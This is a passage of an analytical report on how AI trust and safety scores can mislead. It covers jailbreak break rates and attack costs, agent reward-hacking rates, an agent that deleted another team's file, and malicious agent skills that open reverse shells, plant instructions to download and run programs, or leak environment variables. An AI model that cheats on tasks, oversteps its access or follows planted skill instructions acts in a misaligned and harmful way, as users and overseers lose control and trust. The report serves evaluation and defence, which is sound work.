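|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns are break rates for a single attempt, and the third is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such run, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. An average of the three columns would mix attacks by hostile users with misconduct by agents towards honest users.

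The models come in the same order on all three of these hazards, so a single number would rank them without much loss. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen is harder to sum up, because it cheated in 18.6% of runs and had rates of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. The average is 22%, which understates its dark-pattern rate by more than a quarter. A shop choosing a sales assistant would care most about dark patterns, while a software team choosing a coding agent would care most about cheating. The Safety Index covers none of the three hazards, so Hydrogen could score well on it and still have all three problems.

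The ranking of models can also reverse from one test to another. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates of reward hacking all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. A company whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably choose a different model than a company whose agents work unsupervised on internal code.

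Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of an attack

How often a model complies with a dangerous request on a single attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the first agent safety ranking from Arena, a company known for ranking models by users' votes. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models, in a test environment cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five runs. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, the corresponding figures were 44.2% and 68.3%.

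If the runs had been independent, MiniMax's figure over five runs would have been 1 − 0.558^5, or about 95%. The actual figure is much lower because the model refuses some requests almost every time and accepts others almost every time. The per-run rate hides this pattern, which matters because a request that always works is far more useful to an attacker than one that works occasionally.

Attackers also differ in skill. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of various models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. All the successes came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, so the 2.8% rate is too low for that group and too high for the rest.

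FAR.AI measures safeguards differently, by estimating what an attacker would spend to get past them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts in search of "universal jailbreaks", which are attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber attacks. They estimated that an attacker with their toolkit would spend $58 to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, and $24 to find one for cyber attacks alone. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, and the team put the cost for those models above $14,000. These results date from July 2026, and all the developers have since released newer models.

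The gap between $58 and $14,000 is a factor of more than 240, but it could look trivial on a scale of refusal rates. Two models might refuse 97% and 99% of a fixed list of requests, even though only the first has a weakness that anyone can find cheaply. But costs are hard to include in a total. Because $14,000 is a lower bound, an issuer converting the costs into points would have to invent a value for the two strongest models.

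FAR.AI cautions that the figures reflect the effort of searching with one toolkit and are not prices at which anyone is offering jailbreaks. They also apply only to an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so the gaps between models may differ for an expert attacker.

A dangerous user can also switch models. FAR.AI argues that public security therefore depends on the weakest capable models within reach. A high score may reassure the company that deploys a model, but it means little for public safety if an attacker can spend $58 on another one.

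### How often a failure occurs and how bad it is

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, so on most benchmarks a crude insult and usable instructions for making a weapon would each count as one failure. Of those 36, only 14 gave a principled reason for their levels.

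Pass rates also treat every kind of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often people make such requests in practice:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and use WildChat, a collection of real conversations, to estimate what users ask. The last column below applies their formula. Its values for violence and sexual content differ from their results, which do not follow from the formula.

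| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The model has its lowest refusal rate on violence, but requests for sexual content are so much more common that they produce about six times as many failures. The plain average of the four refusal rates is 89.6%, but the model would refuse only 84.6% of these requests if they arrived in the proportions that WildChat suggests.

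The right proportions depend on the users. A homework helper for teenagers and a service for security researchers would receive very different requests, so the same model would fail at different rates in each. The formula also leaves out severity, though eleven bad replies about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 sexually explicit ones. And it is little help in predicting how a model will handle deliberate attackers, because they choose their requests to suit its weaknesses.

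A trust score leaves out risks that nobody has written a test for. Yu and colleagues classed 81% of the benchmarks as testing only known risks with prepared prompts. Only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. An index that averages twenty such benchmarks may miss the same risks as an index that uses one.

### Margins of error

A score of 82 looks more precise than it is. MLCommons lists three sources of uncertainty in its grades: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the AI models that judge the replies, and a model's tendency to answer the same prompt differently each time.

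A single score can hide how uncertain it is, as Gray Swan's test of reward hacking shows. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as chance alone would produce with 125 independent runs. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just outside that interval but is also uncertain, so it would be rash to choose between the two models on this evidence. Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, is clearly worse than both.

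Mistakes by judges matter most for the safest models. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful replies in 1,000, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. It will flag about 20 replies in total, twice the true number of harmful ones. If the model had given 200 harmful replies, the judge would have flagged 208, only 4% too many. As models improve, a growing share of the differences at the top of a ranking may come from the judge's mistakes.

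More runs would narrow the uncertainty interval due to chance but would not correct a biased judge. Issuers could at least print the interval beside the score. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically report a single figure without an interval.

### New versions and worn-out tests

Model families change quickly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5, and the older figure is well outside the newer model's interval. A company that approved "Claude" based on one grade could end up with a product that behaves quite differently from the one graded.

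The scoring rules also change, as when RiskRubric replaced one of its pillars. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a second version of its Decision Index, which ranks models built to choose between options. The new version introduced a different headline metric, added three evaluations and cut the weight of one old evaluation from 25% to 10% and of two others from 25% to 15%. It also dropped WildGuardTest, a safety test, because of "high saturation". The same score in both versions therefore does not show that a model's performance stayed the same on anything the index measures.

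A test is saturated when nearly every model does so well that it no longer separates them. This has happened to part of an older safety index, *HELM Safety*, for which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models on five benchmarks. AIMS, a Stanford lab, now lists two of the five as saturated, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*. It describes *SimpleSafetyTests* as 100 blunt requests about severe harms, so a single reply separates a score of 99% from 100%. It describes *XSTest* as 450 prompts, some dangerous and some that only sound dangerous.

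Saturated tests raise every model's total and shrink the differences between models. Suppose an issuer averages five tests equally, and every model scores 98 on the two saturated ones. A model that averages 60 on the other three gets 75, and a model that averages 70 gets 81. The first model looks respectable, and a ten-point gap has shrunk to six.

Dropping a saturated test is also risky, because nobody would notice if a future model failed it. An issuer could instead take the test out of the average but still require models to pass it to get a good grade.

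### Grades relative to other models

MLCommons grades a model by comparing it with a reference, which combines the results of the benchmark's two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A model is "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many harmful replies as the reference, "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is less than 0.1% harmful replies.

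MLCommons says that a grade of "Good" indicates risk as low as or lower than that of accessible current models, within the hazards tested. A reader will probably take it to mean that the model is safe, but the grade depends on how the model compares with a reference. If the reference gave harmful replies to 5% of the test prompts, a model that did so for 7% would be "Good". If the reference did so for 0.2%, a model that did so for 0.7% would be "Poor", even though it gave harmful replies a tenth as often as the first model.

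Relative grades can also fall without any change in the model. If the reference gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts this year and 0.5% next year, a model that stays at 0.4% drops from "Very Good" to "Good", and one that stays at 0.8% drops from "Good" to "Fair". A relative grade is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether better models are now available, but it is a poor basis for a contract or regulation that requires a "Good" grade, because the requirement would become stricter or looser as other companies released models.

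### What an agent is allowed to do

The harm an agent can do depends on its access as well as its model. Suppose a model follows one in every hundred malicious instructions it finds in documents, and it finds 1,000 a year. If it only summarises public web pages, the result is ten bad summaries. If it reads email from suppliers and can pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval, the result could be $50,000 in fraudulent payments. If a person had to approve each payment, most of that loss might disappear, even though the model would still follow just as many malicious instructions. The model's trust score would be the same in all three cases.

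Tests of agents have to count actions as well as words. In Arena's ranking, according to 凤凰网, models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for those that replied in words first. (A model that is going to refuse probably says so at once, so forcing it to write first might not help.) In 29.5% of cases, the model acted before it refused. The action may have been as harmless as opening a file. But if an agent has already sent an email, a later refusal is of little use, and a score based on its final answer would still count the run as safe.

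Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM to record an agent's authority. A bill of materials normally lists the components of a piece of software, but theirs lists how freely an agent acts, which tools and passwords it has, what it remembers, when a person must approve an action and what it logs. Of the 13 open-source agents they scored, seven fell into a high-risk region because they had both high autonomy (level A3 or above) and powerful tools (tier T4 or above).

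Only one of the 13 agents got a "High" label from Dutta and Moharir's own composite score, and none got "Critical". The highest score was 71 out of 100, for AutoGPT, and the average was 53.5. At least six of the seven agents in the high-risk region therefore got a milder label than "High". Moderate values on the composite's four other inputs may have offset their autonomy and tools. Dutta and Moharir intend both the region and the score only as guides to which agents need review first. The region seems more useful for that, because it shows the reviewer which two settings to look at.

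These settings can change while the model and the code stay the same. An administrator might add a tool that can delete files, give the agent a password that opens more systems or switch off an approval step. Dutta and Moharir call this "authority drift". They made 33 such changes to their records, and their program identified all of them. This is a modest test, since the program compares the same fields they altered and would miss any change nobody wrote down. Still, the program offers more than a registry's grade can. Adversa AI, for example, scores agents on their default settings, so its ranking cannot reflect the extra access a company grants after installation.

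## What does one number hide about a plugin, a skill or a prompt?

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is the public registry where people share skills and plugins for it. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 in June. Attackers started using the registry early. According to Bhardwaj, Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign.

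ClawHub runs several automatic scanners on the skills it lists, and two research teams have published the results. These show how much the evidence about a skill conflicts before anyone combines it into a verdict.

A skill can do harm through its code or through its text. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of each. A skill called math-calculator contained a script that connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the computer. A skill called google-workspace told the agent, under the heading "Prerequisites", to download and run a program from the internet. An attacker can also use both, with instructions that tell the agent to save a file and a script that later runs it, so that neither part has to look malicious on its own.

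### What the scanners inspect

In mid-2026 ClawHub used three kinds of scanner:

- VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of the web addresses in them. It is best at recognising known malware. OpenClaw says it also has a language model read the files, so it can do more than look up known threats.
- Static analysis searches code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. It cannot judge whether a pattern makes sense for what the skill is supposed to do.
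- SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, considers what the instructions mean. It looks for skills that ask for more access than they need or do something other than what they describe.

None of the three runs the skill to see what happens.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills listed on 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own products.

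### Agreement beyond chance

SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the registry. Most of the flagged skills (81.9%) had a flag from only one scanner.

Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

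κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Static analysis and SkillSpector gave the same result, flagged or not flagged, for 55.1% of skills. If each had flagged skills at random at its usual rate, they would still have agreed on 51.1%. Their kappa is therefore (0.551 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or 0.082, the highest of the three pairs.

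These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags so many more skills than the other scanners. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, the kappa between the two would have been only 0.14. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flag skills at similar rates. At those rates, their kappa could have been as high as 0.91, but it was only 0.054. So although both scanners look for dangerous code, they mostly flag different skills.

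### Suspicious skills and malicious skills

ClawHub also gives each skill an overall verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, assigns the verdict after reading the scanners' results and information about the skill and its publisher. For each verdict, the table shows the share of skills that each scanner had flagged.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
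|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but hardly any of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did almost the reverse. Koc and colleagues attribute this to what each scanner inspects. Malware is usually in the code files, where antivirus engines look for it, whereas excessive access shows up in the instructions.

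That could explain why SkillSpector misses malware, but not why it flagged a smaller share of malicious skills than of clean ones. Missing results may be part of the reason. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, which the study counted as not flagged. If many of the 206 malicious skills were among them, the 6.8% is a poor measure of how well SkillSpector detects malware.

The verdicts are automatic, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as the truth. GPT-5.5's input included VirusTotal's results, so the 72.8% may partly reflect how much GPT-5.5 relied on them. The figures on agreement between scanners don't depend on the verdicts, so they don't have this problem.

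"Malicious" also covers more than one kind of danger. ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser skill that openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot checks. The skill may endanger the websites it visits but not the person who installs it.

To test scanners, Guo and colleagues built a collection of 3,944 skills known to be malicious. They generated 3,214 of these, keeping only skills whose attack worked when a real agent ran them in a sealed test environment. Another 703 came from public registries and sharing sites, 81% of them from just two accounts. VirusTotal's detection rate differed by 66 percentage points depending on which part of the collection they used. It ranked near the top of the 12 tools on the skills found in public and near the bottom on the wider set. A figure such as "detects 70% of malicious skills" therefore means little unless the reader knows which skills were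 tested.

Some scanner rankings ignore the difference between suspicious and malicious skills. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* merges the two before calculating its scores, so a scanner that called every malicious skill "suspicious" would lose no points. The test set has 390 risky skills and 166 normal ones. A scanner that flagged every skill would get an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.82 out of 1.

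### A risk score of 100 and a clean verdict

One ClawHub skill copies meeting transcripts from Granola, a note-taking app, to a folder on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub's verdict was clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct.

ClawHub's *Granola Meeting Transcripts* (2026) lists four findings about the skill:

- It reads the login token that the Granola app stores on the computer and uses it to fetch the user's meetings.
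- It saves transcripts and notes as ordinary files, which may contain private or business information.
- It can run every six hours if the user sets up a schedule.
- It asks the user to install a common Python package without saying which version.

Each finding describes a real risk, but the skill discloses what it does, and it needs access to someone's meetings to copy them. A person who wants searchable notes on a private laptop may reasonably accept those risks, while a lawyer whose meetings are confidential may not.

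According to NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* page, a critical finding adds 50 points to the score, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. The total rises by 30% if the skill contains executable scripts, and any score above 50 comes with the advice "DO NOT INSTALL". Someone who saw only the score of 100 would therefore get the opposite impression from someone who saw only the clean verdict.

Because the score is a sum, many small findings can equal one serious finding. In a skill with a script, ten low-severity findings add up to 65 points, the same as one critical finding, such as a script that sends the user's passwords to a server. A large, useful skill also has more places for a scanner to find something, so its score may be high just because it does a lot.

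A malicious skill can score much lower on SkillSpector's scale than the honest note-copying skill, which got 100. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) shows a sample run on a skill that the security firm Trail of Bits published as a demonstration. The skill is described as summarising spreadsheet files, but it also prints the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. SkillSpector gave it 31 points and a recommendation of caution, while a scanner from Cisco found nothing and rated it safe. SkillSpector may have used only pattern matching in this run, since ClawScan runs it without a language model unless the user has set one up.

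Scores on other sites are also confusing. The *granola* page on ClawKit, a third-party directory, gives the note-copying skill a safety score of 4 out of 5. agentskill.sh's *granola* (2026) page, which covers a different Granola skill, shows a security score of 86 out of 100, where higher is safer, but also lists ten "security issues". At least three of the ten repeat the same minor warning about a hidden folder for different lines of the instructions.

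ClawHub now separates a risk level from an audit status. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines the risk level as how much power a skill or plugin has, and the audit status as advice to the user on how to respond. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might get "Medium" for risk and "Review" for status, which would not imply that it is malicious. The note-copying skill's status is also "Review", so users should read the findings before installing it.

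The evidence behind these labels has also changed. ClawHub's earlier rules, *Safety and Operations*, described audits that included VirusTotal's results. The newer rules list SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawHub's own analysis as the parts of the audit page. A "Pass" from June and one from November may therefore reflect different checks.

Two reviewers who notice the same behaviour can reach different conclusions. On 15 March 2026, two security companies audited agentbench, a skill that runs tests on AI agents, for the registry skills.sh. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentbench* (2026) audit rated the skill safe and noted that the scripts it runs are part of the package. Socket's *agentbench* (2026) audit gave a warning because the skill tells the agent to run scripts from a source without strong proof of origin. Skills.sh shows both results, so a user can see that the disagreement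 is about how far to trust the publisher, which an average score would hide.

### What human reviewers found

Xiong and Zhang, of Monash University, checked ClawHub's scanners (VirusTotal, static analysis and one based on a language model) against human judgment. The three scanners disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they had all scanned.

The researchers then built a reference standard of human judgments to check the scanners against. They could only use skills whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy, which left 276. From these they drew 180 cases, some flagged and some not. Two people with experience in software security judged each case separately, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 cases needed human review and 111 did not.

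Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample to represent the pool of 276 and calculated three rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing review that a scanner flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that were justified. Specificity is the share of acceptable cases that it did not flag. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) |
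| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) |

Static analysis raises few false alarms but misses almost four out of five cases that need review. The language model finds far more of these cases but also raises more false alarms. Their precision intervals overlap, so the audit can't show which method's flags are more reliable.

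The most worrying result is that reviewers thought 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed a closer look. If a registry had given a green badge to every skill in this pool with three clean results, about a quarter of the badges would have gone to skills the reviewers had doubts about.

The reviewers flagged any clear concern about privacy, money or the integrity of a system, which is a much broader standard than malware, so the quarter they flagged were not necessarily all malicious. VirusTotal's sensitivity was low partly because it looks mainly for malware, while the test also counted these other concerns.

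The pool is also small, and it leaves out newer and recently updated skills, because a skill could enter only if its latest version in June matched a copy from an archive that ended on 20 March. The figure for the whole registry may be quite different from 24.16%.

### Stars, comments and downloads

When scanners disagree, a user might look at what other people thought of a skill. But Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of skills on ClawHub had no stars and no comments, and only 1.72% had at least one comment.

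Some skills without stars or comments still need checking. In 84% of the readable ones, the researchers found at least one sign of a powerful ability, such as running commands, connecting to the internet or reading passwords. Their search mostly matched words and patterns, so it shows that a skill mentions an ability, which is weaker evidence than seeing the skill use it.

Downloads are easier to find, and some issuers of trust scores give points for them. Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads and six other simple features, including stars and the number of versions, predicted which skills would still be listed later. In the March data, skills that stayed listed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in the June data they tended to have more. Among the June skills that already existed in March, those that stayed listed again tended to have fewer. None of the seven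 features kept the same relationship with staying listed throughout.

Whether a skill stays listed is a poor measure of its safety, because an author may delete a harmless skill and malware may stay up until someone reports it. The June results also rest on few disappearances, since 97.54% of skills were still listed in July. But the reversals are still a problem for any score that treats popularity as a sign of quality.

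They also matter for the trust score that Bhardwaj proposes for skills, which includes community signals. Bhardwaj proves that additional positive evidence can never lower the score. The proof is useful only if the issuer knows which evidence is positive, and it is not clear that downloads on ClawHub are positive evidence.

### The project around a skill

Many skills are part of larger software projects, and a command that looks alarming in a skill may make sense alongside the rest of the project. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this context matters, using 238,180 skills collected from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplace figures are from March 2026.

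The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.79% for Socket on skills.sh to 41.93% for ClawHub's own scanner on ClawHub. Some of that gap could come from differences between the two marketplaces, but scanners' results also differed on the same skills. Of the 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five scanners had all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

Even a single scanner's results can change greatly over time. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in this study, but only 8% in the data Koc and colleagues collected at the end of May. ClawHub had added tens of thousands of skills in between, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean VirusTotal became more lenient.

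Holzbauer and colleagues then took skills that two tools had both flagged as high risk and used a language model to check whether each one fitted its surrounding project, based on part of the documentation and up to three code files. They combined the result with the project's age, size, activity and popularity. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still counted as suspicious.

This suggests that many alerts are false alarms, but the 0.52% is probably too low. The researchers counted a case as suspicious only if the skill fitted its project and the project itself looked suspicious, so they would not have counted a malicious skill hidden in a legitimate project. They also had to leave out ClawHub, where the large malware campaign took place, because its skills lack a GitHub project to compare them with.

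Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but a sample that small is still compatible with as many as 15% of the projects being harmful.

Combining results across a project can also make skills look riskier. On skills.sh, 19% of skills had a flag from at least one scanner, but 46% of projects contained at least one of those skills. If a registry graded each project by its worst skill, nearly half of the projects would get a bad grade, and projects with many skills would be especially likely to get one.

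The extra check costs about one cent per skill, so a registry could afford to run it on flagged skills and show the result next to the original alert.

### Scores for prompts

A grade for a skill is mostly a grade for written instructions. In the data that Koc and colleagues released, about 80% of the skills consisted of nothing but the SKILL.md file with its instructions, and only 10% included code files. (Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of ClawHub's skills in March, so the exact share is uncertain.)

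Written instructions are harder to check than code. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the best scanner designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in the instructions. When the team generated malicious skills and ran them, 94.5% of the code attacks worked, compared with 75.8% of the instruction attacks. A script does the same thing whenever it runs, but an instruction causes harm only if the agent follows it, so the danger of a prompt depends partly on which model receives it.

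The score also depends on which model judges the prompt. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for malicious skills, and the detection rate ranged from 35% to 95% across four models. Two registries could use the same instructions for their automatic judge and still give very different scores because they chose different models.

A few small tools issue scores for prompts alone, but they measure different things:

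- Graded, a browser extension, shows a "trust score" from A to F as a user types a prompt into a chatbot.
- Lilly Tech Systems' *Prompt Injection Tester* gives a score out of 100 to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It checks whether the prompt includes common defences against attackers.
- *Prompt Scoring*, from the company smallest.ai, rates system prompts from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality. A prompt can be clear and well organised and still tell an agent to do something harmful.

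A developer who posts as techcam describes another tool, which adds up problems such as conflicting instructions and missing limits on the output to get a risk score. It then subtracts the risk score from 100 to get a safety score. The developer compares the tool to a linter, a program that points out likely mistakes in code, and says it does not try to predict what a model will do. That is a sensible use, but users could easily take the name "safety score" to mean such a prediction.

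Some of these scales may also be too harsh to tell prompts apart. In *I pulled 50 system prompts from public GitHub repos and tested them*, Andrei reported an average score of 3.7 out of 100. The best prompt scored 28, and 70% had no defences. This is one developer's informal test, but if most prompts score close to zero, the score does little to help a developer choose between them.

None of these scores accounts for what the agent is allowed to do, so a carelessly written prompt gets the same score whether the agent can only draft replies or can also issue refunds.

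### Can a combined score order a review queue?

A score that is a poor guide to whether a skill is safe might still help reviewers decide which skills to read first. People cannot read every skill in a registry of 65,000, but a rough score could put the ones that need attention near the top.

Hossain and colleagues make this case for their Skill Agentic Risk Score. A language model rates a skill from 0 to 3 on five questions: how easily someone's text could redirect it, how sensitive its data is, how hard its actions are to undo, how far harm could spread, and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills. The score runs from 0 to 10:

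score = (2 × redirection + 1.5 × data + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × spread + 2 × combination) / 2.7

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a skill that searches a mailbox and deletes messages. With ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, it scores 7.2, which counts as high risk, although nothing about it is malicious. They therefore report the risk score separately from their verdict on whether a skill is malicious. They argue that merging them would hide the cases where the two differ, which are often the most informative.

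They also say that the ranking hardly depends on the weights, because the average score for one type of attack moves only from 6.65 to 6.59 if all five questions count equally. But the order of individual skills can change even when an average barely moves. For example, a skill rated 3 each on data and irreversibility and 0 on the rest would score 3.3 under the formula and 4.0 with equal weights. A skill rated 2 on redirection, 2 on spread, 1 on combination and 0 on the rest would score 3.7 under the formula and 3.3 with equal weights, so the two would switch places.

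The ClawHub data offer some support for using a score to order the review queue. SkillSpector's average risk score was 22.1 for skills with a clean verdict and 59.3 for suspicious ones. A reviewer who started with the highest scores would probably find suspicious skills much faster than one who picked at random.

For finding malicious skills, the same queue would be worse than picking at random. About one in 327 skills in the whole registry had a malicious verdict. The rate was about one in 2,300 (14 of 32,856) among skills that SkillSpector flagged and one in 35 (150 of 5,225) among those that VirusTotal flagged. These figures depend on the automatic verdicts, and missing SkillSpector results may exaggerate the contrast, but the gap is very large.

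A queue ordered by the total number of flags would tend to put malicious skills slightly behind suspicious ones, even though the malicious ones are more urgent. The shares in the table of verdicts work out to an average of 0.40 flags for a clean skill, 1.00 for a suspicious one and 0.92 for a malicious one.

A registry could give VirusTotal more weight, or use a rule that sends anything VirusTotal flags to the top of the review queue. That would bring 150 of the 206 malicious skills into the first 5,225 reviews. But VirusTotal flagged only 12.7% of suspicious skills, so reviewers would need another signal to find most of those. Separate queues for malware and for excessive access would probably work better than a single queue. Neither approach would help much with the 50 malicious skills that no scanner flagged.

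The Monash audit allows a similar test with human judgments, although Xiong and Zhang leave review queues to future work. Their published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills in the pool needed review, including about 70 (57%) of the 122 that at least one scanner had flagged and about 37 (24%) of the 154 that none had flagged. Starting with the flagged skills would save time, but a reviewer who stopped there would miss about a third of the skills that needed review.

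Combining the scanners added very little. The language model alone flagged 97 skills, about 65 of which needed review. Adding the skills that only VirusTotal or static analysis flagged would lengthen the queue by 25, only four or five of which needed review. That rate is no higher than the rate among skills with no flags, though the numbers are too small to say that it is lower. Reviewers of this pool would have done about as well by checking the language model's flags first and then spending their remaining time on a random sample of the other skills.

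## Does a trust score predict harm?

A reviewer can judge whether a skill looks risky, but finding out whether risky-looking skills do more harm requires tracking what happens later. Lenders constantly test credit scores this way by comparing them with repayment records.

### How a credit score makes a prediction

A lender builds a score from past loans with known outcomes. Logistic regression estimates how much each fact about a borrower, such as a missed payment, changes the odds of repayment. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, an online textbook chapter, proves that such a model can be equivalent to a scorecard on which each fact earns a number of points. Recorded defaults therefore determine how many points a borrower loses for a missed payment. Issuers of AI trust scores have mostly chosen the weights in their scores by judgement.

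The lender then converts the odds into a score:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. In an example from Datrics' *Scorecard*, the documentation for a credit-scoring tool, a score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 extra points double the odds. The factor is therefore 20 / ln 2, or about 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or about 487.

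| Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 25:1 | 3.8% |
| 600 | 50:1 | 2.0% |
| 620 | 100:1 | 1.0% |
| 640 | 200:1 | 0.5% |

A 20-point difference means the same thing anywhere on this credit score scale, but not on the AI trust scores. A lender can also test the credit score's calibration by checking whether about 20 of every 1,000 borrowers with 600 points default.

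### Testing a predicted probability

An analyst can make the same check across the whole scale with a reliability diagram, by grouping the predictions and plotting the share of cases in which the event happened against each group's predicted probability. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) explains that if a score is well calibrated, the event should happen in about 20% of the cases with a 20% prediction. All the points should then lie close to a diagonal line. Points below the line mean that the score overstates the risk.

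The Brier score condenses the errors into one figure, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a lender gives 500 borrowers a 2% chance of default and another 500 a 10% chance, and 10 of the first group and 50 of the second default. The lender's Brier score is 0.055. A second lender who gave the same two groups 20% and 40% would have a worse score, 0.116. Both lenders rank the borrowers identically, so a measure based only on ranking would give them the same score.

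A useless forecast can get a good Brier score when the event is rare. A lender who gave everyone a 0% chance of default would score 0.060 here, almost as good as the first lender's 0.055. An analyst should therefore compare a Brier score with that of a simple forecast, such as giving everyone the average default rate, which scores 0.056 here.

### Severity and probability in software flaws

Security teams use two well-known scores for software flaws, and only one is a prediction. The other, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow. According to the *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, CVSS is "not a measure of risk". If a software maker announces a flaw without any details, the database scores it as the worst case, a 10.

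The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the flaw's age, online mentions of it and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that runs EPSS, publishes new scores every day.

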